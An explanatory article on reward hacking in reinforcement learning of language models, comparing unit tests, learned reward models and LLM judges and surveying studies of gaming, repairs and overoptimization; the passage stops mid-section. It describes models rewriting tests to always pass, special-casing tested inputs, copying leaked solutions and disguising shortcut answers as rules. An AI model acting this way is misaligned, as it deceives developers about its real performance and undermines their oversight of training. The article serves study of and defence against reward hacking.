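# Unit tests, learned reward models and LLM judges as training rewards: how easily each is gamed, and what mixing them does

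## What are the three kinds of reward, and what does it mean to game one?

During pretraining, a large language model (LLM) learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of one, across an enormous body of text. It can then continue a document convincingly, but it answers questions unevenly and often writes code that fails, so developers train it further. Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy.

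Rewards usually come from one of three kinds of grader. The first is a program that checks the response, for example by running unit tests, which are short scripts that call a piece of code and compare its output with the expected output. The second is a learned reward model, which developers train on preferences between pairs of responses so that it can score new ones. The third is an LLM judge, a language model that developers prompt to grade the response. Each grader only approximates what the developers want, so the model being trained can sometimes raise its score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming the reward.

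### The training loop

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a maths problem. The policy generates several responses, which differ because it draws each token at random from a probability distribution. The grader scores each response, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make responses like the higher-scoring ones more probable. The process then repeats with new prompts.

Training repeats the loop many times. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition exam in mathematics, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run lasted 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses to each question, which implies about 5.3 million scored responses. A type of response that a policy writes once in 100,000 tries would reach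 the grader about 50 times in such a run, which is one reason rare flaws in a grader matter.

Guo and colleagues used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which grades on a curve. It takes the rewards of all the responses to one prompt and turns each into an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for a coding problem and two of them work. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each working program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the first two programs and lowers the probability of those in the other six, weighting each token by the size of its program's advantage.

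Now suppose that one of the six broken programs passes by merely printing the outputs that the tests expect. Three programs then have a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1.29 each. The cheat is reinforced as strongly as the honest solutions, whose own advantage has shrunk. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes. The effect is larger on a harder problem. If none of the eight programs works and only the cheat passes, its advantage is +2.65. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when nearly all the responses in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers this among the biases of GRPO. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and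 the group has no effect.

Many training runs also include a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the resulting objective as

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

where the reference model is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before the training, and β sets the price of moving away from it. In the plain form of the penalty, a response that the policy has made 100 times likelier than the reference model would costs β × ln 100, or about 4.6β. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.001, so such a shift costs less than 0.005 against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so that the penalty applied only to recent movement.

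The penalty matters most when the grader is a learned model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train or design such a grader using samples from the initial policy, so its scores stay accurate when the policy being trained stays close to the initial one. But the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn, and the paper cites recent projects that dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations of GRPO set β to zero.

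### Where the score comes from

A programmatic check is ordinary code. For mathematics, it extracts the final answer from the response, standardises the notation and compares the result with a known answer by matching text, allowing a numerical tolerance or doing algebra. For programming, it runs the response against a test suite. Guo and colleagues required maths answers to be in a box so that a rule could find them, and ran competition code through a compiler and a set of test cases. They added a second reward, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. Programmatic checks take little compute and are repeatable, but they cover only what the programmer thought to include. For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and one that looks only at the final answer gives full marks for a correct guess.

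Some qualities, such as helpfulness, have no answer key. For these, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask annotators which they prefer, and train a model to predict the choice. Nearly all such learned reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that an annotator picks A, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs, which raises the winner's score relative to the loser's wherever the model had the order wrong.

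The formula assumes that each response has one underlying score and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the formula implies that 88% prefer A to C, and it cannot represent circular preferences. It also averages out disagreement. If half the annotators want brevity and half want detail, a short and a long response get equal scores, even though nobody was indifferent between them. Because the training loss depends only on differences, adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, so a score of 4 means little by itself. Wang and colleagues call the result a single uncalibrated number that stands in for many values.

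An LLM judge needs no training of its own. Developers write a prompt containing the question, the response, the grading criteria and, where one exists, the correct answer. The judge replies in text, and a script converts its verdict into a reward. If the judge has the correct answer, it mainly has to decide whether the response agrees with it. Otherwise it has to work out for itself whether the response is right, which may be as hard as solving the original problem. A judge can still be gamed when it has the correct answer. In one run by Ackermann and colleagues, a small policy was trained on grade-school maths using a judge that had the true answer in its prompt, and the policy learned to write responses the judge accepted while its real accuracy collapsed.

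These three classes overlap at the edges. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares numerical reward models and answer-matching verifiers with language models used as reward models, some only prompted and some trained for the job. A trained one, often called a generative reward model, writes out a verdict like a judge but gets its standards from training, like a reward model. Rubric grading is also a mixed case: in the version in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a judge marks each written criterion as met or unmet, and a fixed formula combines the marks, with negative weights for behaviour that the rubric penalises. DeepSeek-R1's reward model for helpfulness was a hybrid too. Guo and colleagues trained it on 66,000 preference pairs, but the preferences came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled.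 The most practical way to separate the classes is by what produces the number during training: running code, a network with a numerical output, or text from a language model.

### What counts as gaming

The true reward is what the developers actually want, such as a working program. The proxy reward is the score that they use in its place. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out a formal test for whether the two can come apart. Take a set of policies, and let J₁ and J₂ be the average returns that a policy earns under two reward functions. The pair of rewards is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

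J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2), so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, so leaving out the kitchen is harmless.

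The harmless case depends on a robot that follows a fixed plan. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the set includes every policy that chooses its actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is constant. Language models are random in this way. In the coding example, a policy that writes a correct program half the time and an honest failure the other half earns 0.5 on the tests and a true reward of 0.5, while a policy that always writes the cheat earns 1 on the tests and a true reward of 0. The tests are therefore hackable even if only one kind of bad program passes them.

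By this standard, practically every reward used on language models is hackable, so the label alone can't be used to separate good graders from bad ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the definition as canonical and calls it particularly strict. A reward counts as hackable if a harmful switch exists, whether or not training would ever make it. In everyday use, researchers mean by reward hacking that a policy has raised the proxy during training without achieving the goal. Drawing on earlier experiments, Skalse and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which both rewards rise at first, then the true reward drops abruptly while the proxy keeps rising.

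### False positives and false negatives

A false positive occurs when a grader accepts a bad response, and a false negative occurs when it rejects a good one. Whether a response is good depends on the true reward that the developers have in mind. Accepting a correct answer reached through a faulty argument is a false positive if they care about valid reasoning, but not if they care only about the answer.

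Gupta and Joshi combine the two error rates into one number, J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate), which is unrelated to the J₁ and J₂ above. When errors are random, J measures how much of the learning signal remains. A grader that wrongly accepts 10% of bad responses and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones has a J of 0.8, and the policy should learn in the right direction, but more slowly. At J = 0 the policy learns nothing, and below zero it learns the wrong thing. Systematic errors differ because they depend on some feature of the response, such as an opening phrase or a format, that a policy can learn to produce. Gaming usually means exploiting systematic false positives.

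It isn't clear that false positives are generally worse than false negatives. In one experiment in the survey, with random errors in unit-test rewards and J fixed at 0.3, the policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, a modest difference. With clean rewards it scored 20.8. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used language models to grade code and checked their grades against real unit tests, but it doesn't settle the question because each grader judged the outputs of a different policy.

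### Why published figures do not rank the three

The conventional view that programs are the hardest graders to game is a reasonable starting point, but the published numbers cannot confirm it because research on each kind of grader measures something different. Guo and colleagues, for example, hold this view. They refused to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. Gupta and Joshi quote an earlier survey's claim that nobody can trick a compiler.

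Work on tests tends to report exploit rates. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker with repeated attempts found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 18.4% when it had a single attempt. Work on judges tends to report false-positive rates, such as the 33.6% that one LLM grader reached on a set of 500 maths problems. These percentages have different denominators. An exploit rate is the share of tasks on which a determined search found at least one bad patch, so a test suite that lets in one wrong patch in a thousand could still count as exploitable. A false-positive rate is the share of bad responses that the judge accepted without anyone trying to fool it.

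Learned reward models fit neither measure well, because a score of 3.2 counts as an acceptance or a rejection only once someone picks a cut-off. Researchers therefore tend to plot the proxy reward during training alongside results from a reference evaluator, a stronger or exact grader that the policy never trains against. The shape of the resulting curve depends on the length of the run and the quality of the reference. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* cautions that agreement with a stronger grader does not prove that a response is correct.

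Another difficulty is that most error rates are measured on a fixed set of responses, while the policy being graded keeps changing during training. One judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Policies also differ between studies, so Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of effects across papers, not their size. Experiments that use the same task and policy avoid most of these problems.

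A fair comparison has to separate four things. The first is how often the grader accepts bad output, preferably output from the policy in question. The second is whether the policy learns to exploit the flaw during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the loophole that a policy exploited first depended on how often the policy already produced the pattern as well as on how often the judge accepted it. The third is how much true performance falls once the policy exploits the flaw. This loss can be small. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points and left accuracy on held-out problems essentially unchanged. The fourth is how easily the flaw can be repaired. A developer can fix a bad test by editing a few lines, while a flaw in a learned reward model may require new data and another round of training, which Guo and colleagues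 gave as their second reason for not using such models on reasoning tasks.

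## How do models game unit tests and other programmatic checks?

Models have four main ways to pass a programmatic check without doing the task. They can write wrong code that the tests fail to catch, write code that recognises the tests' inputs, change the tests or the program that runs them, or copy a solution they can access. The first two depend on gaps in the behaviour that the tests cover, and the last two depend on which files and commands the model can use while it works.

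Programmatic checks have the clear advantage that a confident tone or a long explanation doesn't affect whether a function passes a unit test. But the checker is also software and can have bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives as examples a maths checker that accepts the first number in a response and a code checker that treats printed text as evidence that a program works. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) notes that maths checkers also make mistakes because of brittle parsing.

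### Four routes to an undeserved pass

Wrong code often passes because the tests are incomplete. Each task in SWE-bench gives a model the source code of a real project and a bug report (an "issue"), and asks for a patch. The grader runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that a patch can pass those files and still break behaviour that they don't cover. In one case from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, a generated patch passed even though it didn't raise an error for a point with a complex coordinate, as the developers' fix correctly did. Such a patch may be a flawed but genuine attempt at a fix, with no sign of cheating.

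Special-casing means writing code that detects the tested inputs and treats them differently. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found examples in the training data of an open coding agent, including two patches that would not help a user with different inputs. One detects the exact path that the test checks and skips it. The other detects the seeds that the tests give to a random number generator and returns answers from a table that the model wrote in advance.

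*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment for studying tampering. The model has to reach a target number by combining a given set of numbers, using each once. It receives the puzzle in one file and the test in another, and it can edit both. It can therefore cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The researchers check the answer against the original puzzle, so they know exactly when the model has cheated.

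Models can pass tests by copying the solution if it is left somewhere they can access. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter models on several kinds of computer task, including fixing bugs and adding features to existing software. During training and evaluation, models retrieved bug fixes from a project's version history and recovered the code they were supposed to write from leftover copies on the machine. More thorough tests can't catch this, because the copied code is usually correct, so training rewards models for searching for answers.

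### How often tests accept wrong work and reject good work

Rajan tested how often an attacker model, prompted to game a coding task's tests, could write a patch that passed them without fixing the bug. The attacker saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct patch. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the correct one on 6 to 12 inputs, and counted a task as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (22.4%) were hackable.

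The first version of the audit reported 14 hackable tasks, which appears to be the source of the 28.5% that Gupta and Joshi cite. On three of the 14, the attacker's only passing patches were the correct fix. This happened more often when the attacker couldn't see the correct patch. In that setting, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" matched the real solution. When a bug needs only a small change, the shortest patch that passes the tests may well be the right one.

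The rate depends heavily on the attacker, and on how strictly one defines a wrong patch:

| Attacker in Rajan's audit | Tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently on any input | Tasks where it differs on an input that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the correct patch | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the correct patch | 57.8% | 21.8% |
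| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages over three runs. The right-hand column is the safer measure, because a patch that differs from the official fix on some obscure input may still be valid. The bottom row is closest to training conditions because a policy in training wouldn't normally see the correct patch, although people don't usually tell a policy to cheat. The sample is small and covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

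Models seem to submit far fewer wrong patches when nobody has asked them to cheat. On DeepSWE 1.1, another coding benchmark, Rajan's attacker found incorrect passing patches for 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%). Rajan then examined 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models on the leaderboard and confirmed only 12 as wrong (0.9%). The 0.9% is a lower bound, because a patch counted as wrong only if it failed a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed that it was wrong. A separate audit called TestJack, which used different models and a different rule for confirming errors, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits' results are too far apart for either to be conclusive.

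Wrong patches also get into training data. Developers fine-tuned SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, on 5,016 records of earlier work, kept because their final patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that weren't identical to the correct fix, and 19.4% behaved differently from the fix on an input described in the issue. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong and most of the other differences to be harmless, such as a change in ordering or formatting. The share rises to 10.5% if it includes every patch that either this model or a second one judged wrong. No person checked the models' judgments.

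Small exercises have the same problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) audited MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, using about 105 extra tests per exercise from another project, MBPP+. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from a model before training it. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. About two thirds of the exercises with enough data had no such failures, so a developer can find much of the problem by checking a minority of tasks.

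Tests also reject correct work. According to Rajan, OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the full 500-task benchmark. The rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower than in the audit, because OpenAI chose hard tasks. In GRPO, a correct program that fails a faulty test receives the same negative advantage as a broken one.

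It is hard to write a test suite that neither rejects correct patches nor accepts incorrect ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) is a benchmark for test suites, with 82,579 patches for 619 programming tasks. According to Rajan, it shows that only 9.21% of suites written by language models avoid both errors. But its labels come from each task's official tests, so any mistakes in those tests carry over to the labels.

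### What happens when a policy trains on flawed tests

Training on flawed tests doesn't always make a model much worse. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP exercises, with five runs using the original tests as the reward and five using the larger MBPP+ suite. Everything else was the same. This experiment produced the 8.37-point inflation in training reward that Gupta and Joshi describe. After 400 steps, the models trained with MBPP+ scored 0.20 percentage points higher on held-out problems, and the statistical upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points.

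The original tests did reward bad programs. On exercises that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Others failed because of defects in the extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to code that MBPP+ would reject.

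Training didn't make the model more inclined to write wrong programs that pass the tests. Their share of the rewarded output stayed flat, and the model had made the same mistakes before training. On the exercise that produced the most of them, no two of the 55 confirmed wrong programs were the same. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded errors the model already made, and that the model hadn't learned to exploit the tests. This is good evidence about small models and short runs, but it doesn't rule out an effect in larger models or longer runs.

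A shortcut that works on every task is more dangerous, because each success makes the model more likely to use it on other tasks. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied one such shortcut in logic puzzles about trains. The prompt describes several trains and identifies the ones that go east, and the model must state a rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tests whether the rule gives the right directions for those same trains, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule.

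Helff and colleagues exposed the shortcut by renaming the trains and their cars while leaving the colours and other properties alone, so that a real rule would still give the right answers but a list of the old names would fail. They then trained two copies of one model, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renaming checker. With the ordinary checker, a gap between the model's scores on the two checkers opened partway through training and kept growing. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. Since only the checker differed, this is strong evidence that the weak check caused the model to use the shortcut, although the experiment covers only one type of puzzle.

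Tampering is just as general, since a rewritten test passes whatever the problem was. But when Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on Countdown-Code with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They then asked o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for 16,000 example solutions, kept the 15,599 that passed the test, and fine-tuned models on them before the reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these examples were cheats, because o4-mini had sometimes altered the test when it couldn't find an answer.

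Those few examples led several previously honest models to start cheating within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96.3% of problems, while Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed close to zero. The examples also influenced how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test file, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number every time. The developers' filter couldn't have removed the bad examples because it relied on the test that o4-mini had altered.

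Models also tamper with tests when trying to solve the problems earns little reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters permission to overwrite the test function for LeetCode programming problems, but did not suggest doing so. In roughly the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but with cases that their own programs failed. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they began rewriting the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could never fail. This pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

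Wu and Tang tested how reward for honest solutions affects tampering in two ways. With easier problems, one model never returned to tampering, but the other, which solved fewer of them, did. They also limited how many correct solutions could influence each update, and both models returned to tampering sooner under tighter limits. If this holds more widely, tests that reject correct solutions could encourage cheating as well as slow learning, because they too reduce the reward for honest work.

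The Maco-RL results fit this explanation. In one early run, the model used leaked code in 12.33% of its attempts at CodeWorld tasks, which involve adding features to existing software, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. Given these figures, at most 29% of all attempts can have earned a reward. Honest successes were therefore scarce, and copying accounted for a large part of what the policy was learning from. However, this is an observation from a single run, not an experiment on the cause.

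EleutherAI, an AI research group, had more trouble getting models to game tests. Its researchers wrote about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker, plus a secure checker to detect cheating. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were very slow to learn to exploit the checkers unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that had bugs but passed because the tests were incomplete.

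The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35% of them. When the prompt didn't ask, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Since models that are about equally able to cheat can differ in how often they do it unprompted, predicting the outcome of training requires some knowledge of the model as well as the checker's flaws.

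### Gaming by frontier models

Released models also differ widely in how often they cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests models that use tools and reports exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GPT-4o at 0.9%. The two Claude models also completed more than 86% of the tasks, so a model can do well on this benchmark without exploits. All these models date from 2024 and 2025. A model that used no exploits on these tasks may still cheat on others.

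Helff and colleagues found the naming shortcut in GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with programmatic rewards, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral. These families differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled training experiment. A more telling result is that GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Shortcuts were also more common on harder puzzles, with 458 in the upper ten difficulty levels across all models and 40 in the lower ten. Some answers disguised the list of names as a logical rule, which would make the shortcut harder for a casual reader to notice.

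### Which repairs work?

Adding tests to fix poor coverage removed the inflated reward in Zhang's experiment but hardly improved the trained model. An audit before training estimated how easily bad programs could pass each exercise's tests, and these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of bad programs that the tests later rewarded. A developer who has a stronger set of tests for comparison can run the same audit just by sampling and executing some programs.

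Writing the stronger tests is harder. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, but the correct patch failed 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result, so using them as rewards would have penalised good work. An LLM judge wasn't a reliable substitute for running the tests. In one set-up, it reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan got much better results by accepting a test only if the correct patch passed it and the wrong patch failed it. This produced valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B.

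Each of those tests catches a mistake that somebody has already found, and other mistakes may still pass. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan's attacker still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One of these patches implemented a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

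Hidden tests make special-casing harder because the policy has to guess the inputs. The renaming checker of Helff and colleagues goes further by changing every name that a policy might memorise, so the shortcut no longer earns reward. It works because the researchers know exactly which changes should leave a correct answer intact. Those changes are easy to specify for a puzzle about trains, but much harder for a patch to a large web framework.

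Hiding the tests does not stop models from tampering with them. In Wu and Tang's experiment, the prompt contained only the problem and the outline of the function to write, and the models still overwrote the tests. The direct solution is to isolate the grader by running it where the policy has no permission to change files. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is simpler than their own method, which reduces the reward when a model's internal activity resembles a shortcut. In Maco-RL, Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files against changes.

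Some figures also support isolating the grader. Rajan cites a project that put the grader for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in a separate sandbox and repeatedly attacked and repaired the grader. The success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. Because the project also repaired the tests, the figures don't show how much of the drop came from isolation.

A developer can also check the policy's work and withhold the reward if it cheated, but current evidence suggests that detectors would miss much of the cheating. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested models on 517 records of coding sessions, some honest and some containing any of 54 kinds of exploit. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 63% when it saw sessions alongside others and 45% when it saw each one alone.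 The score penalizes both missed cheats and false alarms. The models had particular difficulty with exploits that depended on the meaning of the code, though newer models may do better.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds a second reward, learned from human demonstrations, to the test result. On Countdown-Code, a policy trained on the test result alone quickly learned to cheat. A policy trained on both rewards cheated very little and solved almost as many puzzles as one trained on the true reward, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. According to the paper, the method won't always prevent gaming. It also relies on demonstrations that mostly show the desired behaviour.

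## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard against a learned reward model?

When a model is trained hard against a learned reward model, the true quality of its responses usually rises and then falls, as Skalse and colleagues describe. Unlike a faulty unit test, which accepts particular wrong programs, a reward model scores every possible response, including responses very different from any that annotators compared, and some of those scores are far too high.

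### Why training finds the overestimates

A reward model's training data typically come mostly from the initial policy, so it has little evidence about other kinds of response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher even at lengths no annotator saw. The initial policy rarely writes answers that long, so the mistake does little harm at first. But training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the policy moves toward very long answers and the mistake becomes common.

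Errors would cause trouble even if the reward model were equally accurate everywhere. Suppose that a response's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary by the same amount. A response that scores 4 points above average then has an expected quality only 2 points above average, because the highest scores tend to go to responses with lucky errors. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is

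variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Under this formula, selecting for higher scores still improves quality, but more slowly than the scores rise. Random error of this kind therefore can't explain why quality eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving away from the reward model's training data.

### Finding the peak

Measuring the decline with human annotators would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these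 pairs. They optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

They compared two ways of optimizing. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, so the policy's weights never change. The alternative was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives. In both cases, the researchers measured how far the result had moved from the initial policy by the distance

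d = √KL(optimized policy, initial policy)

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of 5.9 and a d (its square root) of 2.4.

The gain in gold score, R, closely followed two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly speaking, α determines how much quality improves with distance, and β determines how strongly the reward model's mistakes pull it back down. The researchers tried several formulas and kept the ones that fit the data, rather than deriving them from a theory. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using results up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

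For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at the peak, d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25, with a gain of 1.25. Picking the best of about 1,400 responses gives this KL. At d = 5, the gain is back to zero.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, and the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 (a KL of 7.4) and returns to zero when d = 7.4 (a KL of 55). Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gain to 1.79 and moves it to a KL of 20, so training can go much further before quality starts to fall.

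Larger proxy reward models had a lower β. In reinforcement learning, β fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters while α stayed about the same, so a larger reward model mainly delayed the decline. More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but training four times on the same data made no difference.

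A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score that a policy could reach at a given KL. It only made the policy settle earlier, much like ending the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. The experiment also leaves out annotators' own mistakes, such as preferring an answer that only looks right, because the gold model stands in for the annotators.

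### Do the curves hold for newer reward models?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached when choosing among up to 8,192 responses. This peak grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(ln M) fit better than ln M for the two larger proxies, but ln M fit almost as well for the smallest.

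Either way, the growth is very slow. In the theory that Aouad and colleagues developed, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence from the initial policy, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit, so once K passes the second term, further optimization can't help without more data. If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 24%.

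The theory also helps explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. In the theory, an ideal reward model scores each response at its average true reward given the available comparisons, and optimizing against it would make true quality level off but never fall. The fall must therefore come from how real reward models score unfamiliar responses, not from a shortage of data alone. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies, though, so their results don't directly retest the curve for reinforcement learning.

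Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee good results in training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require the reward model to score the one good response above three others. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses that the models picked in best-of-16 sampling.

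The relationship was much weaker when Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies, as long as the reward model and the policy were closely related. When the two came from different model families, performance dropped significantly, even if the reward model was among the best on the benchmark. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, so these results don't show how far the policies fell afterwards.

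One explanation is that a reward model used in training scores only what the current policy writes, which may differ greatly from the responses in a benchmark, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. Malik and colleagues also cite that paper's finding that the spread of scores matters, because a reward model that gives all of a policy's responses nearly the same score provides little to learn from, even if it ranks them correctly.

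### When a KL penalty cannot help

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as the size of the error grows.

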